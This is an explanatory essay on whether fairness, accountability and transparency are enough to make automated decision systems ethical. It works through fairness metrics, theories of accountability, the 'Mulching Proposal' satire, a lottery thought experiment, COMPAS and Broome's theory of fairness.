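# Are fairness, accountability and transparency enough to make an automated system ethical?

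## What the three criteria require, and the two claims against them

Fairness, accountability and transparency, which researchers often shorten to FAT, are the best-known criteria for judging automated decision systems. These systems are software that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, whose benefit claim goes to a fraud investigator, and which defendant waits for trial in jail. A system is usually considered fair if it does not discriminate, accountable if somebody has to answer for what it does, and transparent if people can find out how and why it reached a decision.

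Critics make two claims against the criteria of fairness, accountability and transparency (FAT). The insufficiency claim is that a system could satisfy all three and still be unethical. The presupposition claim is that nobody can apply or justify the criteria without a prior view of what is good for people or what others owe them. Critics often hold both claims, but the two are independent and call for different evidence.

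### How the criteria came together

Fairness, accountability and transparency have been grouped together for a little over a decade. Researchers in machine learning, in which programs find decision rules in data, have held a workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) every year since 2014, according to *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019). A conference with a wider membership grew out of the workshop and first met in February 2018 at New York University's law school, under the name FAT*. The programme had 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials, and the organisers expected more than 450 people. According to a historical note on the ACM FAccT website, the conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) in 2019 and took its present name, FAccT, right after the 2020 meeting.

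By then the three words had spread beyond the research field. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of 84 sets of ethics guidelines, Anna Jobin and colleagues found transparency in 73, justice and fairness in 68, and responsibility, which they took to include accountability, in 60. Legislators adopted the words too, without settling what they mean. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists the three, along with privacy, as the principles that made it into legislation, and notes that neither the European Union's AI Act nor the OECD's AI principles specify a criterion of fairness.

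### Fairness

The satirical paper *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) contains one of the most compact statements of the framework. It describes a fair system as one "lacking biases which create unfair and discriminatory outcomes", which is circular because it uses "unfair" to explain "fair". Researchers have mostly avoided this circularity by using statistics. Most of the fairness papers that *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) covers deal with differences in outcomes between social groups.

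A group fairness metric is a statistical comparison of a system's decisions or errors between groups. Suppose a bank uses a program to decide on 200 loan applications, 100 from each of two groups. Suppose also that we know which applicants would repay, although no bank can know this. Repayment is the target variable, the measurable quantity that the program's builders train it to predict.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
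|---|---|---|
| Would repay: approved / refused | 40 / 10 | 16 / 4 |
| Would default: approved / refused | 10 / 40 | 16 / 64 |
| Share of all applicants approved | 50 of 100 = 50% | 32 of 100 = 32% |
| Share of good payers refused | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 20 = 20% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 10 of 50 = 20% | 16 of 80 = 20% |
| Share of approved who repay | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 32 = 50% |
| Share of refused who would default | 40 of 50 = 80% | 64 of 68 = 94% |

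*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, reduces dozens of proposed metrics to essentially three. Here $G$ is a person's group, $D=1$ means approval, $Y=1$ means repayment, and the upright bar means "given".

Equal selection rates (the textbook's "independence") require the bank to approve the same share of each group:

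$$P(D=1 \mid G=1) = P(D=1 \mid G=2)$$

The bank in the table fails this metric, with rates of 50% and 32%. People who favour the metric often think the groups have an equal claim to whatever is on offer. Its weakness is that it ignores whom the bank picks from each group. The textbook describes a hypothetical company that hires at the same rate from two groups, but chooses carefully among applicants from one and carelessly among those from the other. This satisfies the metric, but the careless selection leads to a worse record at work for the second group.

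Equal error rates ("separation") compare like with like, taking the target variable as the measure of likeness:

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=1) = P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=2) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

The bank passes this test because, in each group, it wrongly refuses 20% of good payers and wrongly approves 20% of defaulters. The metric draws attention to who is harmed by mistakes. It also treats repayment as a stand-in for merit, so if repayment itself reflects an old injustice, equal error rates are not worth much.

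Equal predictive value (the textbook's "sufficiency", which has nothing to do with the insufficiency claim) starts from the decision and looks forward to the outcome:

$$P(Y=1 \mid D=d, G=1) = P(Y=1 \mid D=d, G=2) \quad \text{for } d = 0 \text{ and } d = 1$$

Approved borrowers should be equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to. The bank fails this test too, since 80% of its approved borrowers in Group 1 repay but only 50% of those in Group 2 do.

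So the same 200 decisions are fair by one metric and unfair by two. The bank could not fix this by being more careful, because a lender generally cannot satisfy all three metrics at once when groups repay at different rates. For instance, to raise approvals in Group 2 to 50, the bank would have to approve 18 more people, but only four of those it refused would repay.

Fairness has other meanings besides these three. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) also lists personal fairness, which means that similar people receive similar treatment, and counterfactual fairness, which means that the decision would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group. Mulligan and colleagues attribute part of the dispute over COMPAS, a criminal justice risk assessment tool, to people using "fairness" to mean different things.

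Each group metric is a property of the joint distribution of group, decision and target, which is in effect a table of counts. Relabelling the "approved" entries as fines or deportations would leave every percentage unchanged.

### Accountability and transparency

"Accountability" is a vaguer word in ordinary use, close to general praise for institutions that behave well. Bovens, a scholar of public administration writing about the European Union, gives it a narrower meaning in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which later writers on AI have largely adopted. He defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. If a bank refuses a loan and the applicant complains to an ombudsman, the bank is the actor and the ombudsman is the forum.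 Many ombudsmen cannot impose fines, and Bovens chose the loose word "consequences" to include them, since bad publicity or pressure from a parliament can also count. But if no consequence is possible, the bank is only supplying information and is not accountable in this sense.

Keyes and colleagues say accountable systems should be "answerable to the people subject to them". This is more demanding than Bovens's account in one respect, because his forum may be a court, an auditor or the actor's own superior, and need not include those people.

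Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, apply the idea to the people who design, develop and deploy AI systems. They break the relationship into seven features, one of which is the standard, meaning the principles, rules or benchmarks against which the forum assesses conduct. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications that run on large language models, lists five features, including standards, and treats accountability as present only when all five are. The definitions include a standard but don't specify what it should be. For example, an official is accountable in Bovens's sense if he has to explain to a ministry why he deported too few people and may lose his job over the answer.

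Transparency is openness about how and why a system reaches its decisions. "How" covers the data, the variables and the way the program combines them. "Why" can mean which inputs lowered a score, or what justifies acting on that score. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) illustrates the difference with a hiring model that discloses which features lowered an applicant's score. The disclosure does not establish that those features reveal a lack of integrity, or that they justify rejecting the applicant. In its usual form, the transparency criterion requires an explanation of which inputs affected the score, but often not a justification for acting on it.

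Transparency and accountability are also easy to confuse. Bovens distinguishes them because a body can publish everything it does without any particular forum examining it. Turilli and Floridi (2009) argue in *The ethics of information transparency* that transparency is a condition that can help or hinder ethical principles, rather than an ethical principle itself.

### Procedure, distribution and substance

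The two claims against the criteria depend on what kind of requirement each criterion is. A procedural criterion governs how someone makes a decision, whatever the decision is. A distributive criterion governs how benefits and burdens fall among people. A substantive criterion governs what someone does or brings about. In military conscription, for example, a rule that officials must draw names in a public lottery is procedural, and a rule that they must take the same share of young men from rich and poor districts is distributive. A ban on sending children to war, or on fighting the war at all, is substantive.

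Philosophers often divide fairness into procedural and substantive notions. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a book chapter from Cambridge University Press, uses this division and counts any goal that a decision should achieve, including equality, as substantive. Keeping distribution separate is useful here because people can share almost anything equally, so an instruction to share equally is incomplete until someone specifies what to share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* notes that principles of distributive justice differ over which goods they cover, such as income, wealth or opportunities.

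Accountability and transparency are procedural under this classification. Group fairness metrics are distributive because they compare groups' shares of approvals or errors. The Cambridge chapter cites the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's view that most mathematical fairness metrics are rooted in a distributive idea of justice. Fairness can also be procedural, as in applying a rule consistently. None of the three criteria is substantive in its usual form.

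Substantive criteria usually draw on a theory of value, an account of what is good or bad, for whom, and how goods compare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* similarly defines the term in its narrow sense as the study of which things are good and how good they are. Three kinds of theory matter for automated decisions.

On a welfare view, what counts is how well people's lives go, which economists commonly represent as a single number called utility. On a capability view, what counts is people's real freedom to do or be things they have reason to value. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) draws on the work of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum to develop a version of this view for AI, with a basic minimum that everyone can claim. The paper objects to using a single number because doing so assumes that every part of a life fits on one scale and that trading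 one part for another is never wrong in itself. On a rights-based view, people have duties to do certain things for each person, and not to do certain things to them, even when breaking those duties would benefit others.

Rights concern what people owe one another, which is different from what is good, so they do not fit neatly under "value". It would be good for a tenant if a stranger paid the rent, but the stranger does not owe it. A doctor may owe a patient the truth even when it leaves the patient no better off. The presupposition claim therefore covers what is good *or* owed. If it covered only what is good, it would assume without argument that anyone who starts from rights is wrong.

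### The two claims as arguments

The insufficiency claim runs as follows.

1. In their usual form, the FAT criteria restrict how people reach decisions with a system and how approvals, refusals and errors fall across groups. They do not restrict what the decisions do to people.
2. Some acts are wrong whatever procedure leads to them and however evenly they fall.
3. So a system could carry out such an act and satisfy every FAT criterion.
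4. So satisfying the FAT criteria is not enough to make a system ethical.

This claim is about what is possible, so one coherent example would establish it, even if nobody has built such a system. How worried we should be depends a great deal on whether anyone has built one or is likely to.

The first step is the most open to attack. Someone who finds it absurd to call a killing machine fair will reply that "fair" already rules it out. That is a serious answer, but it makes a ban on killing part of fairness. No comparison between groups could have supplied that ban, so whoever gives the answer has to explain where it came from. Adding more to the criteria to escape the insufficiency claim therefore leaves people more exposed to the presupposition claim.

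A weaker claim, that fairness alone is not enough, is not very controversial. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* calls algorithmic fairness a necessary but not sufficient condition of just AI. That leaves open whether accountability and transparency would make up the shortfall. It is also unclear whether anyone thought the three criteria sufficient together. When Keyes and colleagues summarise the framework, they list what systems should be in order to be ethical, which strictly gives necessary conditions; the step to "and then we can rest easy" is part of the satire. ACM FAccT itself includes among its research questions whether people should hand decisions to computing systems at all. The insufficiency claim is an objection to using the criteria as a complete test, and the field as a whole does not have to defend that use.

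The presupposition claim has more parts.

1. To apply the criteria, someone has to choose which benefits and burdens to compare, which differences between people justify different treatment, what standard a forum will use, and which facts an explanation must include.
2. To justify the criteria, someone has to explain who is better off, or who gets what others owe them, when a system satisfies them.
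3. Nobody can make those choices or give that explanation without some view of what is good for people or what others owe them.
4. So nobody can apply or justify the FAT criteria without such a view.

An auditor with no opinions about the good life can compute 50% and 32%, and the textbook is right that, given the joint distribution, whether a system satisfies a metric has an unambiguous answer. The claim therefore holds only if "apply" includes choosing the metric and treating a gap as a wrong that someone should put right, which is a reasonable use of the word. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* makes the related point that statistical correction cannot settle which criterion is legitimate. Even treating like cases alike requires deciding which differences matter. In the Cambridge chapter's example, a system gives every speeding driver the same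 fine, including one who is rushing to see a sick relative in hospital, and this treats like cases alike only if the reason for speeding doesn't matter.

The argument above, if it works, shows only that people who apply the criteria rely on a *view* of what is good. Such a view can be as simple as the belief that jail is bad for people, which hardly anyone disputes. A *theory* of value does much more, because it ranks goods against each other. Showing that people need a theory would take a further argument, presumably from cases in which goods conflict and simple beliefs don't settle which matters more.

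Neither the insufficiency claim nor the presupposition claim entails the other. Correct spelling doesn't make a blackmail note acceptable, but nobody needs a moral view to check the spelling. The FAT criteria might likewise be incomplete but usable without a moral view. Conversely, perhaps nobody can apply "fair" without an account of what people owe one another, but once they have the right account, a system that satisfies the criteria might have nothing else wrong with it.

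Different evidence therefore bears on each claim. An invented case can prove the insufficiency claim. It gives much less support to the presupposition claim, which is general and would fail if even one of the criteria could be applied and justified without a view of what is good or what is owed. Supporting that claim means taking the criteria one at a time and finding where such a view comes in. Formal results can help by showing what a metric takes as an input. The history of a deployed system can show that its builders made a value judgement, perhaps without noticing, but it cannot show that every builder must. Surveys of published research are weaker evidence still. They can show that researchers leave their values unstated, but those researchers may still have relied on them throughout.

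The two claims also require different repairs. If only the insufficiency claim is true, regulators can keep the three criteria and add a fourth, such as a list of things no system may do. If the presupposition claim is also true, adding a fourth criterion doesn't fix the original three, because the bank's auditor still has to decide which row of the table to look at, and why.

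## Invented cases: a system that passes every test and kills people

The best-known invented case against the FAT criteria is *A Mulching Proposal*, the 2019 satire quoted earlier. Keyes and colleagues pose as researchers helping a food company to behave ethically. The company picks out old people with few social ties, kills them and turns them into a nutritious slurry. The researchers never object to the killing. They audit the program that picks the victims, improve its fairness, accountability and transparency, and announce that the system is now more ethical. The paper imitates Jonathan Swift's *A Modest Proposal* (1729), which recommends in the same reasonable tone that the Irish poor sell their babies as food.

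### The audit

To test for fairness, the researchers run 900 images of people through the program and calculate the share it selects from each group, defined by race and gender. The program selects 44.6% of white cisgender men (men who are not transgender) but only 0.7% of the group it selects least often, which is a very bad result for a bias audit. After the researchers correct the program, it selects between 41.2% and 56.9% of every group.

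The figure for white cisgender men in the second table is still 44.6%. The program became more equal only by selecting more people from the other groups. In the group that had the lowest rate, it would have sent seven of every 1,000 people to their deaths before the correction and at least 412 after it.

These tables compare selection rates, the simplest of the three metrics from the loan example. That metric requires only that the rates be equal, so the company could have satisfied it by selecting nobody or everybody. Philosophers call it "levelling down" when people become equal only because some are made worse off, and they disagree about whether that is an improvement in any respect.

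The paper also promises a comparison of error rates, but its tables contain only selection rates. It's hard to see what would count as an error here. The researchers would have to know who *should* have become food, and the only available standard is the company's own, which is to choose people with few social ties. Killing a lonely person would therefore count as a correct decision, and killing someone with many ties would count as an error.

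The other two criteria take less work. For accountability, the company gives each selected person ten seconds to object, followed by a 30-day period in which only survivors can appeal. For transparency, it puts up a public website about the system.

### What a counterexample can prove

An invented case like this one is a counterexample to a particular belief. *In Defense of the Trolley Method* (Stoner and Swartwood, 2025) describes how such cases work. The writer of the case picks a belief that readers may hold and describes a situation in which most of them will make a judgement that contradicts it. If readers stand by the judgement after thinking it over, they have a reason to give up the belief. In the mulching case, readers judge that the company should not be killing people, which contradicts the belief that a system is ethical if it is fair, accountable and transparent.

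A counterexample can fail because readers cannot imagine the case, or because their judgement comes from prejudice or the story's wording. It may also leave out so much that readers fill the gaps differently and reach opposite verdicts. These problems do little to weaken the mulching case, because the judgement that the killing is wrong is about as secure as moral judgements get. The case is more open to doubt on whether the system satisfies the criteria of fairness, accountability and transparency. If it doesn't, the judgement doesn't contradict the belief that meeting those criteria is enough to make a system ethical.

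A successful counterexample to a general belief may show little about real cases. Stoner and Swartwood discuss the familiar story in which torturing a prisoner is the only way to find a bomb and save many innocent people. They think the story can show that hardly anyone, on reflection, believes torture is wrong in every conceivable situation, but that it is a gross abuse of the story to conclude that real governments should have torture available. Likewise, the mulching case can refute the belief that meeting the FAT criteria is enough to make a system ethical, but it cannot show that bias audits do harm, or that any system now in use resembles the company's.

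In *Slurry-as-a-Service*, a sequel written by two of the three original satirists and others, Hong, Eiger and colleagues (2026) explain in a footnote that they don't mean to condemn every attempt to align AI with human values. They argue that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough if technology built that way can still do harm. In the sequel, the company has replaced FAT with "pluralistic alignment", which means training language models to reflect the values of different communities. Its audit compares the rate at which the program kills each group with the rate the community prefers, and for the three communities in the table the two never differ by more than four percentage points. The audit no longer tests for equality, so if a town wants to be rid of its immigrants, the program can score well by killing them.

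### Whether the company really satisfies the criteria

A defender of the FAT criteria can argue that the company fails them when they are properly understood. The researchers audit for race and gender but never for age, even though the system kills only old people. People have ten seconds to object, which is too short to count as an appeal, and an appeal that begins after the person's death does little to remedy the harm.

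Principles published by researchers in the field support this reply. In *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues ask developers to provide visible avenues of redress for harm to individuals or society, and to name someone responsible for timely remedies. They also ask that algorithms not have "discriminatory or unjust impacts" when developers compare demographic groups. Their checklist of traits to consider includes race, sex, religion and country of origin, but not age. However, they offer the list as examples and say they left some terms under-specified on purpose so that the principles would apply widely, so it would be unreasonable to read them as permitting a system to discriminate by age.

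The reply is right about the satire as written. The sham audit is part of the joke, but it weakens the argument because a reader can blame the sham. We can repair the case by making the audit honest, then see whether the verdict changes.

Suppose that a government takes over the scheme. Once a year, a computer randomly selects one in every 10,000 people from a register of all adults, regardless of age, race, gender, wealth or number of friends. The government publishes the code, and anyone can watch the draw and check it. Each person selected gets six months' notice, a lawyer and a hearing before independent judges. If officials have broken the rules, the judges can cancel the selection and dismiss those officials. The government then kills everyone whose selection stands and turns them into food, although there is no famine.

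The fairness metrics are easy to check. Let $D=1$ mean selection for death, and let $Y$ be any other fact about a person that an auditor might think relevant. Because the draw ignores everything about everyone,

$$P(D=1 \mid Y=y, G=g) = P(D=1 \mid G=g) = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

for every group $g$ and every value $y$. Selection rates are therefore equal, and so are error rates, whatever the auditor decides to count as an error. (A single draw will come out slightly uneven by luck, but everyone faces the same chance.) Equal predictive value has nothing to apply to, since a lottery doesn't predict anything. The system also treats similar people similarly, and changing a person's group would not change the result. The complaint about age has gone.

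The lottery does equally well on accountability and transparency. Officials have to answer to judges who can dismiss them, which meets Bovens's definition of accountability. Anyone can find out how the computer chose a person, and the explanation is short.

The appeals are harder to settle. A selected woman might tell the judges that the draw was conducted properly but that the government has no business killing her. If the judges can accept this argument, they will have to accept it from everyone, and the scheme will end. A critic may say that the hearings are a sham if the judges can't accept it, but that test seems too strict. Courts often decide whether officials applied a law correctly without having the power to strike it down, and we don't usually conclude that those officials are unaccountable.

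The "properly understood" reply still works after the repair only if one of the criteria includes a rule against killing. Diakopoulos and colleagues take accountability to include an obligation to mitigate potential harms, so their account allows this. But anyone who relies on that obligation must say which harms count and how much mitigation is enough, which leads to the presupposition claim.

Philosophers have discussed a similar lottery for about fifty years. Harris (1975), in *The Survival Lottery*, imagines that surgeons have perfected organ transplants. Everyone has a number, and whenever two or more patients are dying for lack of organs, a central computer picks a suitable healthy person at random, whom doctors kill to save the others. Harris makes a serious case for the scheme, arguing that fewer people would die early and everyone's chance of a long life might improve. *Utility and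 the Survival Lottery* (1977) considers a voluntary version, run as a mutual benefit society.

A government could run the food lottery, Harris's lottery and the voluntary society with the same kind of published code, equal chances and the same judges. An auditor who looked only at fairness, accountability and transparency would rate them all the same. Yet hardly anyone would defend killing people for food that nobody needs, while Harris has argued for killing them to save more lives, and a society that people join by choice seems different from both. The cases differ morally in what the killing is for and whether the victims agreed to the risk.

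Harris suspects that opponents of the transplant lottery may have only moral intuition to support their view. The objection to the food lottery also relies on intuition to some extent, since the example wouldn't persuade somebody who saw nothing wrong with the lottery. Counterexamples generally have this limitation, but it isn't serious when the judgement is this widely shared.

### Whether anyone thought the criteria were sufficient

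Another reply to the mulching case is that nobody thinks meeting the FAT criteria is enough to make a system ethical. On this view, researchers proposed the criteria as some of the things to check, so it is no surprise that a murderous system could pass them.

*Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022), written for the ACM, lists nine principles. Legitimacy comes first and minimising harm second, while transparency is fourth and accountability eighth. It adds that transparency "should not be used to legitimize a system". Some critics go further and hold that nobody should ask whether a system is fair until they have settled whether it is legitimate. Under the ACM principles, the mulching company would fail on harm regardless of what its website disclosed. Diakopoulos and colleagues say they omitted privacy and the effects of human experimentation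 from their principles because others had covered them well, and they encourage developers to consider both.

Members of the FAT* conference have also discussed whether some systems should exist at all. In *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) describe a session at that year's meeting on how, when and why to refuse to build a technology. They held it partly because the problem is "so infrequently discussed", and they thought that many people trained in machine learning had not heard the question put clearly. This suggests that not everyone understood the criteria to be only part of what makes a system ethical.

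Some writers use language that suggests fairness, accountability and transparency are enough. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) refers to them as the theoretical aspects "comprising an ethical system". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) quotes a 2018 paper by Green and Hu, which describes the dominant view in machine learning that a system is "necessarily fair" if it satisfies the chosen fairness criteria. Neither passage is conclusive, because the first may be loose wording in a literature review and the second describes a view about fairness rather than ethics as a whole.

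The market for hiring software provides better evidence. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, reports that companies selling software to screen job applicants advertise the bias audits their products have passed. As far as Narayanan knows, none has let independent auditors check whether the software can predict who will do the job well. Their customers may never have considered whether fairness is sufficient for ethics, but they are buying the software reassured by an audit that leaves out most of what could be wrong with it.

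The "never meant to be sufficient" reply is mostly correct historically about careful researchers, but less so about how people use the criteria. It doesn't rebut the insufficiency claim, because anyone who gives it agrees that the claim is true. The repaired case doesn't undermine the reply either, since someone who never thought the criteria sufficient can agree that the food lottery shows they aren't. But whoever gives this reply must then say what else a system needs, and other frameworks don't reliably provide an answer. London and Heidari point out that roughly half of the published frameworks for ethical AI never mention producing a benefit.

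### Whether an absurd case can teach anything

Some readers will still find the exercise too easy, because nobody needs a checklist to see that a company shouldn't kill old people for food. Checklists are for projects that common sense hasn't already ruled out, and a checklist that fails to rule out mass killing might still be very good for finding biased loan decisions.

Stoner and Swartwood answer the general worry about extreme cases with a puzzle about probability. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host opens another door with nothing behind it and offers the contestant the chance to switch. Most people wrongly think that switching makes no difference. If there are a hundred doors and the host opens 98 empty ones, almost everyone sees that the contestant should switch. Nobody will ever play the hundred-door game, but it corrects a mistake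 that people make about the ordinary one. The mulching case may do the same for the belief that passing the tests makes a system acceptable. People who hold that belief apply it to banks and courts as well.

The worry that the food lottery is too simplified is harder to answer. Furman argues in *What Use Are Real-World Cases for Philosophers?* that thought experiments work by removing distracting detail, but can remove relevant detail too. The food lottery leaves out any uncertainty about what the system does to people and any good purpose to weigh against the harm. In real systems, somebody usually has a respectable reason for what they are doing. Conscription by public lottery into an unjust war is a realistic case similar to the food lottery, but even there the government will say that the war is just.

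Narayanan offers a case much closer to ordinary practice. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) gives criminal defendants a score for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that its false positive rate, the share of defendants flagged as high risk among those who did not go on to reoffend, was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. The argument that followed was almost entirely about that disparity. Narayanan asks whether it would have been just to use COMPAS if the reporters had found no disparity.

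Jailing people before trial because of their risk score means locking them up for something they haven't done and may never do. Critics call this precrime, and say that it fails to treat people as responsible agents and turns criminal justice into a way of keeping dangerous people off the streets. Jail also burdens defendants' families and neighbours, and a better risk score may delay deeper reform. Unlike the complaint about disparity, none of these objections depends on comparing one defendant with another.

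Narayanan's question removes only the racial disparity, so it tests only whether fairness is enough. To test whether fairness, accountability and transparency are enough together, we should also suppose that the court publishes the scoring formula and gives each defendant a proper hearing to challenge the score. Those changes deal with another objection Narayanan mentions, that risk scores are hard to understand and contest, but the objection to precrime remains.

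Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. Respondents considered even short jail stays so bad that, by Stevenson and Mayson's reckoning, only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify detention. The researchers concluded that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Narayanan allows that other methods might give different answers, but if they are right, a court using COMPAS would be jailing Black and white defendants without sufficient reason, even if the tool treated both groups equally.

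The COMPAS case is a weaker counterexample than the food lottery, though. Plenty of people think a state may hold a dangerous defendant until trial, and they would accept COMPAS without the disparity. Narayanan doesn't take a side, and says only that the debate is worth having. The case is more useful as a reply to the charge of absurdity. Two people could agree on every number in the audit, accept that the hearings were proper, and still disagree about whether the court should use the score, a question common sense had not settled before the audit.

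Hiring software is another realistic case, and its verdict may be easier to agree on. In one test, a video-interview tool gave much higher scores to the same recording after testers digitally added a bookshelf behind the candidate or glasses to the candidate's face. Suppose such a tool is no better than a random number generator, as Narayanan has said of some of them. Then it selects every group at the same rate and has equal error rates, for the same reason that the food lottery does. Narayanan thinks it still harms people, because making their livelihoods depend on performing for a machine demeans them. Employers mostly use these tools on applicants for low-paid work in shops and call centres, and rarely on the psychologists and engineers who build them. Narayanan doubts that transparency would stop this. He suspects that many employers don't care whether the tools work, because the tools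 save money and help as a legal defence.

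## Fairness as comparison: why it needs an account of what people are owed

"Treat like cases alike" is one of the oldest rules of fairness. The auditor in the loan example follows a version of it when she checks whether good payers in both groups have the same chance of a loan. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought the rule's wording stays constant while the criterion for deciding when two cases are alike varies. The presupposition claim, as it applies to fairness, is about that criterion.

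### Westen's argument that equality is empty

The legal scholar Peter Westen gave the best-known argument on this point in "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982). The rule that we should treat like people alike must refer to people who are alike in the ways that matter morally. If it meant alike in every respect, it would apply to nobody, since no two people are identical, and if it meant alike in some respect, we would have to treat everybody the same. But to know which ways matter morally, we already need a standard for how to treat people, and once we have that standard, we can just apply it. Two borrowers who meet the bank's conditions both get loans because each meets the conditions, and the instruction to treat them alike adds nothing.

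*The Substance of Equality* (Waldron, 1991), a review of Westen's later book on the subject, illustrates the argument with a proposal to count graduates' votes twice. An opponent might object that people are equally rational and so should have equal votes. The underlying principle, that the weight of a vote should depend on the voter's rationality, doesn't mention equality. It gives people equal votes if they are equally rational and unequal votes if they aren't.

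Whether people are equally rational depends on how finely we measure. An IQ test shows large differences between adults, but a test of whether someone can reason at all shows very few. Waldron compares this to weighing two objects of 15.71 and 16.01 ounces, which differ on a scientific balance but not on a grocer's scale. The right scale depends on why we are weighing them. An auditor who treats approval rates of 50% and 48% as close enough to equal has made the same kind of choice.

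Westen concluded that equality is incomplete without an outside standard and superfluous once we have one. The claim that fairness presupposes an account of what people are owed depends only on the first point, which is much harder to deny than the second.

Software makes the incompleteness of fairness as comparison more of a practical problem. One common idea is that a decision is unfair if it is arbitrary, meaning that it treats people differently without a relevant reason. The Cambridge chapter raises the concern that automated systems pass this test too easily, because they are often built to find differences that predict something. Suppose the make of an applicant's phone predicts whether they will default on a loan. People with different phones are then statistically unlike cases. But the bank can't determine from the correlation whether it may treat them differently, because that depends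 on what a lender owes its applicants.

### Complaints that need no comparison

In "Noncomparative Justice" (1974), the philosopher Joel Feinberg drew a related distinction between comparative justice, where what a person is due depends on how others fare or what they are like, and noncomparative justice, where it depends only on facts about her. Voting is usually a comparative matter, since the value of one person's vote depends on the weight of everyone else's. Punishing an innocent man is a noncomparative matter, since we can tell it is unjust without asking how the courts treated anyone else.

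People often describe noncomparative wrongs in the language of equality. In one of Waldron's examples, the police break up black citizens' demonstrations but not white citizens'. The black demonstrators might complain of unequal treatment, but they wouldn't be satisfied if the police began to break up everyone's demonstrations. They want the police to respect a right that they would have even if nobody else wanted to demonstrate. Westen makes the same point with an example from the philosopher William Frankena, in which a ruler boils his subjects in oil and then jumps in himself. The ruler treats everyone equally but unjustly. The mulching company's crime is also a noncomparative wrong.

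A less gruesome example comes from Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?* Schools in Washington, DC, scored teachers with a system called IMPACT, and in 2010 they fired those in roughly the bottom 2%. Much of a teacher's score came from an estimate of how far that teacher had raised pupils' results in annual tests. The estimates were poor at separating bad teaching from the effects of poverty on pupils. Rubel and colleagues observe that these flaws might be spread evenly among teachers, in which case the system wouldn't be obviously unfair. A good teacher who lost her job to a bad measurement would still have a complaint. (They suspect that the burden in fact fell more heavily on teachers in poor districts, but this complaint doesn't depend on that.)

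All the group fairness metrics are comparative, so none of them can detect a wrong that the system does equally to everyone. The analysis of fairness itself therefore supports the insufficiency claim, without relying on any story about killing people for food. The presupposition claim also needs a reason to think that even the comparative part of fairness depends on a view of what people owe one another.

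### Three patients and one medicine

The philosopher John Broome offered the most precise account of the comparative part of fairness in "Fairness" (1990). He says that some reasons for giving a person a good are duties owed to that person, and he calls these reasons claims. Piller, in *Treating Broome Fairly*, explains that needing something isn't always enough to give someone a claim to it. If I need an onion for my dinner, I may have a claim on a neighbour I have helped, but not on everyone who owns an onion.

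Fairness, for Broome, requires us to satisfy claims in proportion to their strength. As Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, point out, this takes two facts about each claim. Its amount $a_i$ is how much of the good would satisfy it fully, and its strength $w_i$ is how much weight it has beside the other claims. If person $i$ receives $x_i$, a division is fair when

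$$\frac{x_i}{a_i} = k\,w_i$$

with the same $k$ for everyone, and nobody getting more than the full amount of their claim.

Suppose a hospital has 60 ml of a medicine and three patients with the same disease, aged 20, 50 and 80. Each needs 60 ml for a full treatment, and a smaller dose gives a proportionally smaller benefit. The patients therefore have claims to equal amounts of the medicine, but the strength of each claim depends on what the hospital owes its patients. Here are three possible accounts of what it owes them.

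| What the hospital owes | Strength of claims (ages 20, 50, 80) | Fair division of 60 ml |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment to anyone who is ill | 1 : 1 : 1 | 20, 20, 20 |
| Help towards a life of 80 years | 2 : 1 : 0 | 40, 20, 0 |
| Treatment, plus gratitude to the oldest patient, who volunteered for a dangerous trial of the medicine | 1 : 1 : 4 | 10, 10, 40 |

In the middle row, the patients are 60, 30 and 0 years short of 80. The 4 in the bottom row is a guess at how much gratitude should count, and someone would have to make that guess.

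Each division is perfectly fair if its row correctly states what the hospital owes, and unfair if either of the other rows does. Broome's formula fits all three divisions, so we can't use it to choose between them. Broome didn't expect it to settle that choice, and although he mentions needs, rights and debts of gratitude as possible sources of claims, he offers no complete theory of where claims come from. Piller uses the contrast between young and old patients to show that applying the theory requires a further ethical judgement about what people have claims *to*.

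The formula also leaves $k$ open. If the three claims are equally strong, giving each person 10 ml is as fair as giving each 20 ml or nothing. Broome accepts this and says that people with equal claims are treated with perfect fairness if they all get the same, "however large or small the amount may be". Throwing all the medicine away satisfies the formula however strong each claim is, because $k$ can be zero. Any other division is fair for only one ratio of strengths. So without deciding what it owed anybody, a hospital could know that a division was fair by this formula only if nobody got any medicine.

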